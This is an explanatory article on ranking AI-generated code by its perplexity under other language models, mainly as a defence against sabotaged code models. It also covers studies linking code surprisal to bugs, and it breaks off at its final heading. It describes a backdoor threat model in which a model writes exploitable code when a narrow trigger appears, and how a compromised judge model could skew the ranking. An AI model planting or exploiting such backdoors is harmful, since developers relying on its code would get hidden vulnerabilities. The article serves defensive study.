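# Ranking Generated Code by Its Likelihood under Other Language Models: How Perplexity Screening Works and Where It Fails

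## Token probabilities, perplexity and the naturalness of code

Perplexity screening checks code that a language model has written. A different language model assigns a probability to each small piece of the code. Improbable code drops down the ranking or goes to a human reviewer.

The method is meant to guard against sabotage. Anyone can publish a language model on a public hosting site, and a malicious publisher could train one to write sound code most of the time but exploitable code when a request contains a certain cue. In *Beyond Trusting Trust*, McDanel (2025) argued that nobody can currently find such behaviour by inspecting a model's internal numbers. He proposed having other, independently trained models rate each version of the code, with the user keeping the version that has the best average rating.

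The *source model* is the model that wrote the code, and a *reference model* is a different model that takes that code as input. A *candidate* is one of several programs written for the same request.

### How a model scores text it did not write

Language models work on tokens, which are short chunks of text. A keyword such as `return` is usually one token, while a long variable name may break into several. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing*, the standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to each possible next word. By the chain rule, the probability of a whole text is the product of each token's probability given all the tokens before it.

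A model writes code one token at a time. It computes a list of probabilities for the next token, a sampling routine picks one, and the model runs again with that token added to the text. Scoring takes only a single pass because the text already exists. The reference model takes the request and the candidate as input and computes a list of probabilities for every position, each based only on the tokens before it. A script then looks up the probability of the token that actually appears at each position, without running the code.

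The request comes first, as context, and its own tokens do not count towards the score. It strongly affects how likely the code is. A line that opens a network connection is almost inevitable in answer to "write a chat client" but very odd in answer to "sort this list". McDanel's printed formula leaves out the request and conditions each token only on the code before it. Read literally, it measures whether the candidate looks like ordinary code, which is a weaker test than whether it looks like an ordinary answer to the request.

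A token with little text before it is hard to predict, so scoring long files requires some care. In *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025) scored 2,254 files from GitHub with 18 openly available models. They slid an overlapping window of up to 2,048 tokens along each file, so that nearly every token had a long stretch of earlier code as context. Earlier work had cut files into separate chunks and scored the first tokens of each chunk without the code that preceded them.

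### Surprisal, average surprisal and perplexity

Write q for the request and w₁, w₂, …, wₙ for the n tokens of the candidate. The *surprisal* of the token at position k is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reference model gave it:

surprisal of wₖ = −ln P(wₖ | q, w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and the surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Surprisal is measured in nats with the natural logarithm and in bits with base 2, and one bit is 0.693 nats. Jurafsky and Martin explain that multiplying many probabilities soon gives a number too small for a computer to store, and that adding their logarithms keeps the same information while avoiding this problem.

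The *average surprisal* of the candidate is the sum of its surprisals divided by the number of tokens, and *perplexity* is the exponential of that average:

average surprisal = (1/n) × (surprisal of w₁ + … + surprisal of wₙ)

perplexity = exp(average surprisal)

Suppose a user asks for a function that computes a mean, and the candidate contains the line `return total / count;`. If the line is treated as five tokens, the reference model might assign them the invented probabilities in this table.

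| Token | Probability | Surprisal in nats | Share of the line's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.90 | 0.105 | 4% |
| `total` | 0.50 | 0.693 | 28% |
| `/` | 0.99 | 0.010 | under 1% |
| `count` | 0.20 | 1.609 | 65% |
| `;` | 0.95 | 0.051 | 2% |

The surprisals add up to 2.469 nats over five tokens, which gives an average surprisal of 0.494 nats and a perplexity of 1.64. This means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 1.64 equally likely tokens. Nearly two thirds of the total comes from `count`, even though nothing is wrong with that name. The programmer could also have called the variable `n` or `size`, so the reference model's probability was spread over all of these names.

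The average log-probability is also the logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For these five tokens, the geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) is 0.610, and its reciprocal is the perplexity, 1.64. The arithmetic mean is 0.708. A very improbable token lowers the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean. If the probability of `count` fell from 0.20 to 0.01, the arithmetic mean would fall only to 0.670, while the geometric mean would drop to 0.335 and the perplexity would rise to 2.98. One improbable token therefore noticeably raises the perplexity of a five-token line, but in a program of a thousand tokens the same fall would change the average log-probability very little, because the sum is divided by n.

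Many software papers use "entropy" or "cross-entropy" to mean average surprisal, usually measured in bits. Their tokens tend to be whole words and symbols of the programming language rather than the chunks that current models use, so bits-per-token figures from different papers are not directly comparable.

A perplexity value is hard to interpret without knowing the programming language and the reference model. Kotti and colleagues found that Shell scripts had high perplexity and Java had low perplexity under all their models, and that comments raised perplexity modestly. The values depended on the model, but for any given model, the order of the languages stayed largely the same across different collections of code. A fixed cut-off would therefore flag a lot of Shell and let a lot of Java through. Comparing candidates that answer the same request in the same language avoids much of this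 problem.

### The naturalness of code

The idea that a program's predictability is useful to measure is older than large language models. In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) observed that a programming language permits enormous variety but programmers use little of it. They hypothesized that "the programs that real people actually write are mostly simple and rather repetitive", so a statistical model could capture the repetition. In later work, *naturalness* means how predictable a piece of code is to a model trained on ordinary code.

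Hindle and colleagues used n-gram models, which estimate a token's probability by counting. A 4-gram model estimates it from only the three preceding tokens. It counts how often those three tokens occur in sequence in the training code and how often the given token comes next, then divides the second count by the first. A sequence that never occurred in training would get a probability of zero and an infinite surprisal, so they used smoothing, a standard correction that reserves a little probability for unseen sequences.

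*On the Naturalness of Software* trained and tested such models on ten Java projects and two collections of English prose, using 90% of the lines in each for training and measuring average surprisal on the remaining 10%. For English, surprisal averaged about 10 bits per token without context and just under 8 bits with the longest contexts. For Java it was far lower, under 2 bits in some cases. A surprisal of 8 bits corresponds to a perplexity of 256, or 256 equally likely options per token, and 2 bits corresponds to a perplexity of 4. Most of the reduction in surprisal came from the first two or three tokens of context. A later version of the paper, in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, puts the typical figure for code at 3 to 4 bits and concludes that 8 to 16 guesses may well be enough to find the next token.

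Hindle and colleagues tested whether their models had learned anything beyond Java's rigid grammar. They trained a model on each of the ten projects and tested it on the other nine. If the models had learned only grammar, a model trained on one project should do as well on another. Average surprisal was always lower within a project than across projects, so Java code has regularity beyond its grammar, but the experiment does not measure how much of the gap between Java and English is due to grammar.

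Rahman (2018), in *Analyzing the Predictability of Source Code*, examined that quantity directly. In a collection of 134 open-source projects, separators, keywords and operators made up 59% of all Java tokens. With those tokens included, English needed up to 2.9 times as many bits per token as Java. After he removed them, along with common function words from the English, the ratio was about 1.5. When he compared Java with English posts about programming from the question-and-answer site StackOverflow, the gap fell to 20% or less. Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019), in *Natural Software Revisited*, therefore concluded that code is repetitive "only at levels slightly above English".

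Other researchers reached the opposite conclusion. Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, compared five programming languages with English under three kinds of model and found code more predictable in every comparison. For Java, the gap was about 3 bits with a plain n-gram model, 4.3 with a small neural network, and 5.4 with an n-gram model that also kept a running count of recent tokens. Haskell was closest to English but still about 2 bits or more below it. They too removed syntax tokens, and Java remained more repetitive than English. A follow-up study by Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues, *Do People Prefer “Natural” code?*, reports that the gap widened after the removal and attributes the conflicting results to different ways of removing syntax.

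Screening needs ordinary code to be predictable enough for departures to show. Results from both sides of the argument about English support that, so screening does not depend on which side is right. Rahman's count of syntax tokens is more of a problem. If more than half the tokens in a Java file are brackets, semicolons and similar syntax, and most of these are nearly certain in context, then a large part of any average over the file reflects how predictable its punctuation is.

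### From improbable to suspect

McDanel expects a comparison across models to uncover "statistically unnatural outputs that suggest malicious tampering". The phrase combines two claims that need separate evidence: that code with a low probability under the reference model is unusual, and that unusual code is more likely than ordinary code to be harmful.

Code that a model rates as improbable is unusual relative to the code the model was trained on. The literature often treats improbable code as unusual by definition; *CodeBERT-nt* (2022), a paper on measuring naturalness with a neural model, describes high entropy as the mark of code that is unusual relative to regular code. In the experiment with ten Java projects, however, code that scored badly under a model trained on another project was normal in its own project, which had its own vocabulary and habits. Current reference models are trained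 on far more code than a single project contains, which reduces the problem, but it probably remains for a company's private library or a rarely used language.

Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about treating unusual code as harmful. They rewrote expressions from real Java and Python programs without changing what they compute, for instance by turning `a + b` into `b + a`. In Java, arithmetic swaps of this kind raised the average surprisal of the affected tokens by about 0.75 bits under a general n-gram model, which makes the original about 1.68 times as probable per token as the rewritten version. Under a model that also tracked the recent code in the file, surprisal rose by about 3 bits, which makes the original about eight times as probable per token. The increase reflected a departure from programmers' habits, which human readers share to some extent. When 60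 participants chose between two equivalent versions of a line, they agreed with the general model 62% of the time.

Surprisal may still correlate with harm on average, since mistakes are often unusual and there is evidence that lines with bugs are less predictable than lines without them. But bugs are accidental, so the same may not hold for code that somebody altered on purpose.

### Measuring how well a detector works

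To test either claim, researchers treat the score as a detector and count its successes and errors on items whose true status they know. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates contain tampered code, and that a screener flags every candidate above some level of average surprisal. It flags 8 of the tampered candidates and 50 of the untampered ones. *Recall* is the share of the bad items that the detector catches, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of the good items that it flags by mistake, here 50 out of 990, or about 5%. Even at these rates, only 8 of the 58 flagged candidates, about one in seven, contain tampered code, because untampered candidates are so much more common.

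A stricter cut-off gives fewer false alarms but also catches fewer bad items. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids the choice of a cut-off. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad item a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one. If two tampered programs have average surprisals of 0.9 and 0.5, and three honest ones have 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, the tampered program scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that good items tend to get more suspicious scores than bad ones. Because AUROC covers every possible cut-off, including ones that no reviewer would tolerate, a detector with a value of 0.9 can still miss most of the bad items at a false-positive rate of 1%.

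## Ranking candidates by the scores of the other models

In McDanel's procedure, each model answers the same request and then scores the candidates that the other models wrote.

### The compromised compiler

The procedure counters an attack on compilers, which translate human-readable source code into the binary code a machine runs. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described a C compiler that he had altered in two steps. He first made it recognise the source code of the Unix login command and translate it wrongly, so that login would accept a password of his choosing as well as the user's own. Anybody who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this addition, so he added a routine that recognised the compiler's own source code and put both additions back into the binary.

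The C compiler is a C program, so an existing compiler binary has to translate every new version. After compiling the altered source once, Thompson could delete both additions from it, because the new binary would reinsert them whenever it compiled the compiler. The login command stayed compromised "with no trace in source anywhere". He concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code.

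McDanel considers sabotage harder to find in a language model's weights than in Thompson's binary, because compiled instructions follow fixed logic and a patient analyst can find a planted one. A model's sabotage could be triggered by something as narrow as a particular copyright header or author's name, which ordinary tests would rarely include. A developer who found the exploitable code might also attribute it to a hallucination or poor programming.

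Screening is possible because the analogy fails in one respect. Thompson's harmful instructions appear in no source code, whereas a sabotaged code model can do damage only through the code it outputs, which other models can take as input.

### The leave-one-out score

Let M₁, …, Mₙ be the models and cᵢ the candidate that model Mᵢ writes. Here n counts models, and |cᵢ| is the number of tokens in the candidate. For every judge Mⱼ other than the source model, McDanel computes the average log-probability of the candidate:

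L(cᵢ, Mⱼ) = (1/|cᵢ|) × Σₖ log P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁, Mⱼ)

He then averages these values over the n − 1 judges and reverses the sign:

score(cᵢ) = −(1/(n − 1)) × Σ L(cᵢ, Mⱼ), summed over every j except i

The score is therefore the candidate's average surprisal per token, averaged over the judges. If a candidate averages 0.30 nats per token under one of two judges and 0.50 under the other, its score is 0.40. The candidate with the lowest score ranks first.

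Under McDanel's formula, a low likelihood raises a candidate's score, but he writes that honest models should give altered code a low likelihood, "reducing its overall score" and so preventing its selection. A programmer who followed that description and kept the candidate with the highest score would pick the most suspicious one every time.

The caption of his diagram also describes the winner as the candidate with the lowest average perplexity, which may not be the candidate with the lowest average surprisal that the formula selects. Suppose two judges give one candidate surprisals of 0.20 and 1.00, and give another 0.62 and 0.62. The first candidate wins on average surprisal, 0.60 to 0.62, but loses on average perplexity, 1.97 to 1.86, because the exponential gives extra weight to the higher surprisal. That extra weight may be justified in a security tool, but the formula does not include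 it.

A model does not score its own candidate, because it would almost always favour it. If a model samples text from its own unaltered probabilities, then on average no other model can assign that text a lower total surprisal. The problem is worse with a compromised model, because its training has made the exploitable code likely whenever the trigger is present, so it would assign low surprisal to its own sabotaged code.

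McDanel assumes that the models have diverse origins, so that they do not all share the same hidden vulnerability. He also assumes that the malicious edit is large relative to the whole program, because the score averages over every token. Diversity may be hard to arrange, because models with different names can descend from the same original, and he warns that attackers could publish altered variants of popular open models.

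The paper reports no experiment, names no panel of models, and gives no detection rate. Its suggestion that the ranking might also improve code quality in general is untested too. But the formulas are specific enough to show some problems without an experiment.

### Each candidate faces a different panel

The source model doesn't score its own candidate, so no two candidates have the same set of judges. This can distort the ranking because some models, called harsh judges here, give higher surprisals than others to nearly everything. In this invented example, models A, B and C wrote candidates a, b and c, and the entries are average surprisals in nats per token.

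| Judge | a | b | c | Judge's own mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.30 | – | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.52 | – | 0.51 |
| Score under McDanel's formula | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.35 | |
| Score after subtracting each judge's mean | −0.015 | −0.005 | +0.020 | |

Candidate c wins under the original formula, even though both of its judges, A and B, rank it last. It wins because model C scores harshly and scores every candidate except its own. Subtracting each judge's mean from its scores removes most of this advantage. Judge A's scores of 0.32 and 0.36, for instance, become −0.02 and +0.02. After the correction, a ranks first and c ranks last.

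A simple model shows how large the distortion can get. Suppose that the surprisal judge j gives to candidate i is tᵢ + hⱼ, where tᵢ is how unusual the candidate is and hⱼ is how harsh the judge is. If H is the sum of all the harshness values, the original formula gives

score(cᵢ) = tᵢ + (H − hᵢ)/(n − 1)

so every candidate gets a discount equal to its own source model's harshness divided by n − 1. In the example, C's mean is about 0.18 nats above those of A and B, which is worth roughly 0.09 nats to candidate c. That outweighs the 0.04 nats by which each of its judges preferred the alternative. The discount shrinks as the panel grows, but a panel of three or four models leaves plenty of it.

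Under the same simple model, subtracting each judge's mean preserves the true order of the candidates but shrinks the gaps between them. It multiplies each gap by 1 − 1/(n − 1)², because each mean leaves out the judge's own candidate. This factor is 3/4 with three models and 15/16 with five. With two models it is zero, because each judge scores only one candidate. Every corrected score is then 0, and no calculation can separate a harsh judge from a bad candidate, so the method needs at least three models.

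A user can also compare candidates in pairs, counting only the judges that scored both. Candidate a scores better than b under C and better than c under B, and b scores better than c under A, so a wins both of its comparisons. The resulting ranking agrees with the corrected averages here, but the method ignores the size of each difference. A judge that assigns one candidate an extremely low likelihood counts no more than a judge whose two scores barely differ.

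Real models can differ in harshness much more than those in the example. *XGen-Q* (2025) presents a language model for analysing malware and compares its perplexity on malicious code with that of other models. On assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions, XGen-Q had a perplexity of 1.530, a baseline the paper calls DS-1.3B had 9.183, and Phi-4 had 16.713. These correspond to average surprisals of 0.43, 2.22 and 2.82 nats. XGen-Q is an extreme case because its developers adapted it to this kind of material, but even the two baselines are 0.60 nats apart. Some of that gap may come from differences in how they divide text into tokens.

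The gaps also changed with the type of code. DS-1.3B's average surprisal was about 1.8 nats above XGen-Q's on assembly code but only 0.9 above on source code. Each judge's mean surprisal therefore has to be calculated from candidates for the same request, or at least from very similar code.

A judge may also assign lower perplexity to candidates from models that resemble it. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2024), a study of perplexity as a way to detect machine-written code, found that the raw perplexity under a given detection model varied with the model that had written the code. Subtracting one number per judge cannot remove a bias that affects only some candidates.

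*One Size Does Not Fit All* also tested a score based on the difference in perplexity between the original code and altered copies of it, and attributes the score's steadier performance across source models to this comparison. The same idea could work in a ranking, since each candidate would supply its own baseline under each judge. Whether it would help against sabotage is unknown, because the study tested for machine authorship. The altered copies would also multiply the number of texts to score.

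Harshness also matters for security. A compromised model judges all the other candidates, and if it scores them all harshly, the original formula favors its own candidate. Subtracting the judge's mean score removes this advantage but doesn't help when the judge is harsh towards only one honest candidate. Taking the median over the judges would limit that effect once each candidate has at least three judges.

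### Tokens, bytes and different tokenizers

McDanel divides by |cᵢ|, as though a candidate had the same length for every model. But each model has its own tokenizer, the routine that cuts text into tokens, and two tokenizers will usually cut the same program into different numbers of tokens. The judge has to use its own tokens because it assigns probabilities only to those.

Two models can give a program the same probability but different average surprisals per token, because their tokenizers split it differently. Suppose both give a 120-byte candidate a total surprisal of 12 nats (a byte is one character of ordinary English text or code). If one tokenizer splits the candidate into 30 tokens and the other into 40, the averages are 0.40 and 0.30 nats per token, and the candidate appears less probable under the first model. Dividing by bytes instead gives 0.10 nats per byte for both.

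per-byte score = total surprisal / number of bytes = average surprisal × (tokens / bytes)

The score divides total surprisal by the number of bytes because total surprisal grows with length, and ranking by totals would mostly pick the shortest program. The number of bytes depends only on the text, so scores can be compared across tokenizers.

Subtracting each judge's mean does not fully correct for differences between tokenizers. A tokenizer that produces fewer tokens scales up all of a judge's per-token scores, including the differences between candidates. Suppose both judges assign a second 120-byte candidate a log-probability 3 nats lower than the first, and the token counts stay at 30 and 40. The difference is 0.10 nats per token for one judge and 0.075 for the other, so the judge with fewer tokens has a third more influence on the ranking. With per-byte scores, both differences are 0.025,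 so it makes sense to compute those first and then subtract the means.

Dividing surprisal by token count can mislead even when there is only one judge. An unusual variable name often splits into several tokens, and the later ones may be easy to predict from the first. These add little to the total surprisal but still increase the token count, so they lower the average. Suppose two candidates are each 120 bytes long, and the first has a total surprisal of 12 nats over 30 tokens while the second has 14 nats over 40 tokens. The second looks better per token, at 0.35 nats against 0.40, although the judge assigns it about one-seventh the probability of the first. Dividing by bytes ranks them correctly, with 0.100 nats per byte for the first and 0.117 for the second.

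Scoring by surprisal per byte can unfairly favor wordy programs, because indentation and long, repetitive names add many bytes but hardly any surprisal. Removing comments and applying one automatic formatter to all candidates would probably reduce this effect, but it would also discard any warning signs in the comments.

### The number of scoring passes

Each of the n judges scores n − 1 candidates, which makes n(n − 1) scoring passes on top of the n runs that generate the code. Three models need 6 passes, five need 20 and ten need 90. McDanel acknowledges the extra delay and computation and argues that the reduced risk may justify them.

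Scoring code in one pass takes much less compute than generating it, and subtracting means and dividing by bytes require no further passes. But comparing each candidate with ten altered copies would increase the number of passes for five models from 20 to 220.

Using separate models to write and judge the candidates can avoid the quadratic growth. With m judges and n candidates, scoring takes m × n passes, or 15 for three judges and five candidates. The same judges score every candidate, so a judge whose scores are all higher by a fixed amount raises every average equally and does not change the order.

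### Which models can serve as judges

A judge has to return log-probabilities for code that the user supplies. Many commercial services have offered log-probabilities only for text that the model generates. Those values would give a model's score for its own candidate, which McDanel's formula leaves out. Asking a model to repeat another model's code would not help, because the log-probabilities would then measure how easily the model copies text already in its prompt.

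OpenAI once had a suitable service. Its *Create completion* page documents an `echo` setting, which returns the prompt together with the completion, and a `logprobs` setting for log-probabilities. The page lists only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, davinci-002 and babbage-002 for this service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for all three, and a later OpenAI list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes them.

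OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes log-probabilities for its chat models' output tokens only. Access has become less consistent with reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer. Reasoning models have not provided log-probabilities since o1-preview, according to a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum. Another user reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that GPT-5.1 did return them for its output with reasoning switched off. If reasoning must still be off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol probably return none, because OpenAI does not let users switch it off in those models.

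Other large developers offer no better access. Programmers can call Anthropic's Claude models through software written for OpenAI's service, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* marks both log-probability settings as "Ignored". Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explained how to get log-probabilities for the tokens that Gemini models generated. In the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a programmer asked why newer models did not return them and was told that this was intended and that Gemini 3 models no longer provide them.

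Companies that host other developers' openly available models are more useful here, but their features differ. Together AI describes returning one log-probability per output token for chat requests. Fireworks AI's *Create Completion* describes a setting, `echo_last`, that returns the last N tokens of the prompt, and recommends using it to get their log-probabilities. A user can therefore send the request followed by the candidate, set N to the candidate's length in that judge's tokens, and add up the returned log-probabilities.

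People who run the judges on their own hardware do not depend on these policies. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, has a `prompt_logprobs` setting that returns the log-probability of every input token. An answer on the vLLM forum, *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?*, lists perplexity calculation among the setting's uses.

In 2026, the judges will mostly be open models, while any model can write a candidate. McDanel's symmetrical arrangement therefore won't work for a group that includes the leading commercial models, and a separate panel of judges is the practical choice. The drawback is a narrower range of judges, drawn largely from the publicly released models whose tampering he was worried about.

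## Do improbable lines contain more bugs?

When developers fix a bug, the project's version history keeps both the lines they removed and the lines they added, so researchers can compare the surprisal of buggy lines with that of their replacements and of the surrounding code. Buggy lines tend to be less predictable, but the difference is small compared with how much ordinary lines vary.

### Buggy, fixed and ordinary lines

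In *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015), Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues took snapshots of ten Java projects every three months and collected the changes made between snapshots. They counted a change as a bug fix if its description contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error", which gave 8,296 fixes among 38,003 changes. They labeled the lines that a fix deleted as buggy and the lines it added as fixed. After excluding changes that deleted no lines or more than 30, they had 88,058 buggy lines, 204,242 fixed lines and 58.4 million unchanged lines.

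Their *cache language model* combined two n-gram models. One learned from the project's other files, and the other, the cache, learned only from the file under examination:

P(token) = γ/(γ + H) × P_project + H/(γ + H) × P_file

H is the number of times the neighbouring tokens occur in the cache, and γ is a constant. The more often the file repeats a sequence, the more weight the file's own patterns get in the probability estimate.

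In one bug from Netty, a networking library, a programmer called `setSuccess` in a file that had already used `trySuccess` three times. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose that γ is 1, that all three uses followed the same tokens, and that the project model gives `setSuccess` a probability of 0.04 and `trySuccess` 0.02. The combined model then gives `trySuccess` 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.755 and `setSuccess` 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. In the real case, correcting the name lowered the line's average surprisal from 5.96 to 1.34 bits per token.

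The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the average differences in bits per token. Each row includes only fixes that deleted at most the stated number of lines from a file.

| Most lines deleted | Buggy lines above ordinary lines | Cohen's d | Fall from buggy to fixed lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 to 1.80 | 0.56 | 1.52 to 1.62 |
| 5 | 1.41 to 1.48 | 0.47 | 1.19 to 1.26 |
| 10 | 1.13 to 1.18 | 0.37 | 0.88 to 0.94 |
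| 20 | 0.91 to 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 to 0.70 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.53 to 0.58 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual lines vary. If surprisal followed a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a d of 0.56 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.65, and a d of 0.26 to about 0.57. Both AUROCs are closer to guessing (0.5) than to reliable detection.

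The gap shrinks as the fixes get larger. Ray and colleagues suggest that a large fix also deletes many ordinary lines only indirectly related to the bug, which lower the average.

The researchers chose one cache setting by maximizing the gap between buggy and other lines in two of the ten projects, Elasticsearch and Netty. This may have inflated the results for those two, but the other eight also show the gap. A smaller check on three C and C++ projects gave similar figures, with a gap of 1.61 to 2.23 bits for the smallest fixes.

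The results in the last column of the table are less certain. For the smallest fixes, the fall in surprisal has an effect size of 0.51. For all fixes, the paper gives 0.38 in one place and 0.18 in another, and only 0.18 fits the trend in the other rows. In 2022, other researchers repeated the comparison on two collections of bug fixes that exclude unrelated changes. They confirmed that buggy lines are often less predictable than bug-free ones, but found that the fixed lines were, on average, just as unpredictable as the buggy lines they replaced. If that is right, high surprisal may mark the kind of code in which programmers make mistakes, rather than the mistakes themselves.

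### Choosing lines for review

Because bugs are rare, flagging improbable lines produces many false alarms even if buggy lines really are less probable on average. Suppose a reviewer sets the cut-off to flag 5% of ordinary lines. With a d of 0.26 and the same bell-curve assumption, it would also flag about 8% of buggy lines. In the Java data, the flagged lines would include roughly 7,300 buggy ones and 2.9 million ordinary ones, or about one buggy line in 400.

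Part of the difficulty is that some kinds of line are always hard to predict. Class and method declarations introduce new names and so have high surprisal, while the first line of a `for` loop is usually repetitive. Ray and colleagues therefore compared each line only with others of its type:

z = (surprisal of the line − average for its type) / standard deviation for its type

They also gave more weight to types that had often contained bugs in the past, so the score reflects the project's bug history as well as predictability.

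The test of these rankings measured how many bugs a reviewer would find by working down the list, excluding bugs whose fix removed 15 or more lines. When the reviewer inspected 5% of the lines, plain surprisal scored only 17% better than a random order. With both corrections, it scored more than twice as high as a random order.

They then compared the corrected ranking with PMD and FindBugs, two programs that search Java code for known patterns of error. The test covered 32 releases of five Apache projects and counted only bugs that users or developers reported after release. The language model performed about as well as either program, though its results varied more between projects than PMD's. The best average result came from keeping each program's priority levels and using surprisal to order the warnings within each level. Unlike a warning from PMD or FindBugs, a surprisal score doesn't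 indicate what might be wrong with the line.

### Later models and measures

A better language model doesn't necessarily find more bugs. In *Exploring the Naturalness of Buggy Code with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lanchantin and Gao (2018) replaced the n-gram model with an LSTM, a neural network that can carry information across long stretches of text. They tested it on more than 10,000 buggy lines from Elasticsearch and an equal number of other lines. Buggy lines averaged 1.65 on their per-character measure and the other lines averaged 1.59. The LSTM's AUROC was only slightly better than the n-gram model's.

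*CodeBERT-nt* used CodeBERT, a neural model trained on more than six million GitHub projects. The study hid one token at a time, had the model predict it from the code on both sides, and recorded the probability of the model's top prediction. This differs from surprisal because the top prediction may not be the actual token. The data came from 2,510 buggy versions of 40 Java projects, in which people had manually separated the bug fixes from unrelated changes. Excluding lines such as imports and field declarations left 2,253 versions.

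Ranking lines by the model's least confident guess in each line worked better than ranking them by its average confidence over the line. With this ranking, the first buggy line appeared about 11 percentage points earlier than in a random order. *CodeBERT-nt* gave buggy lines an earlier average position than a random order did in roughly 62% of comparisons. Compared with an n-gram model trained on the project itself, it was slightly better at finding the first buggy line but slightly worse on the average position of all buggy lines. Ranking lines by their number of tokens did no better than chance, so line length alone did not explain the signal.

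These methods score each line separately, so they can miss a mistake that involves several lines. For example, one line may set an object to null, meaning that it holds nothing, and a later line may try to use it. Both lines are common, but together they crash the program. In *Dependency-Aware Code Naturalness*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called DAN, which builds a graph connecting each statement with the ones that affect it, then scores short sequences of connected lines. They tested it on about 1,300 bugs from three collections.

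The main measure was the area under a curve plotting buggy lines found against lines inspected, divided by the area for a perfect ranking. Over the first 20% of lines, DAN improved on a line-by-line n-gram score by 15% to 28%, depending on the collection, and on *CodeBERT-nt* by 14% to 40%. DAN placed the first buggy line only slightly earlier than the n-gram score did.

The absolute scores are much less impressive. A random order would find buggy lines at a steady rate, so it would score at least 0.5 on this measure over the whole list. DAN's n-gram version scored 0.474, 0.499 and 0.667 on the three collections, while *CodeBERT-nt* scored between 0.263 and 0.373. Scores below 0.5 could arise if the methods left some buggy lines out of the ranking. The comparison supports the claim that connections between lines help, but without a random baseline it doesn't show that the rankings are good.

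### Entropy-delta

In *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair*, Yang, Kolak and colleagues (2024) tested larger models on program repair. Automatic repair tools first guess which line is faulty, then try many patches until one passes the project's tests. They usually choose the line using spectrum-based fault localisation (SBFL), which gives a line a high score if failing tests run it often and passing tests rarely do. Many lines get the same score, so surprisal can help break the ties.

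The three models, InCoder, StarCoder and Code Llama, had 6.7 to 15.5 billion parameters and used the code before and after a line. The table shows how often each method ranked the faulty line first or in the top five across 395 Java bugs.

| Method | First | First five |
|---|---|---|
| SBFL alone | 24 | 94 |
| InCoder alone | 38 | 116 |
| StarCoder alone | 9 | 55 |
| Code Llama alone | 5 | 41 |
| SBFL's first six lines, reordered by InCoder | 55 | 141 |
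| SBFL's first six lines, reordered by StarCoder | 28 | 144 |
| SBFL's first six lines, reordered by Code Llama | 25 | 145 |

The rise from 94 to 145 is less informative than it looks. Reordering six lines and keeping five removes only one line, so even a poor model would usually keep the faulty one. The gain also requires that at least 51 bugs had their faulty line in sixth place, or tied for it, before the reordering. Ranking the faulty line first is a harder test, and only InCoder, the smallest model, made much difference on it. When InCoder reordered the results of two stronger machine-learning tools, the number of bugs whose faulty line ranked first fell from 69 to 57 for one tool and from 87 to 81 for the other.

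For patches, the researchers measured the change in surprisal, which they call *entropy-delta*:

entropy-delta = average surprisal of the original code − average surprisal of the replacement

A positive value means the patch made the code more predictable. Both versions occupy the same place in the program, so the surrounding code does not shrink the difference as it would in a whole-program average.

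Chart 4, a bug in a Java charting library, shows how the measure works. The faulty line used an object without checking that it existed. The developer added the check and simplified the line inside it, which lowered that line's surprisal from 1.59 to 1.34. Here are the values for three patches:

| Patch | Entropy-delta |
|---|---|
| Correct | +0.25 |
| Fails the tests | −0.39 |
| Passes the tests but is wrong | −1.18 |

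The correct patch ranks first, but the other two are in the wrong order for a tool looking for a patch that passes. The +0.25 equals the fall in surprisal on the simplified line alone, so the added check, which fixes the bug, does not seem to contribute to the score.

The repair tool TBar spends about 92% of its time running tests. Trying its patches in order of entropy-delta saved a mean of 24 test runs per bug, but the median saving was only 5, so a minority of bugs accounted for much of the benefit. Of 72 patches that passed the tests, 60 moved up the list and 12 moved down.

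A further experiment used 1,290 patches for 197 bugs. All the patches passed the tests, but only one per bug was correct. Entropy-delta ranked the correct patch first for 127 bugs (64%), compared with 85 for Shibboleth, a specialised tool. On a separate set of 2,147 patches, the researchers classified every patch with a positive entropy-delta as correct. This rule accepted 76% of the correct patches and rejected 62% of the incorrect ones, so more than a third of the incorrect patches had made the code more predictable.

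These bugs come from Defects4J, a public collection that may be in the models' training data. When GPT-4 fixed Chart 4, it also cited the developer's original change. If the other models had also memorized developers' fixes, correct patches that resembled those fixes would get a lower surprisal for that reason alone. Yang, Kolak and colleagues consider the risk smaller in their study because they scored newly generated patches and did not ask the models to write fixes.

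### Predictable code can still be wrong

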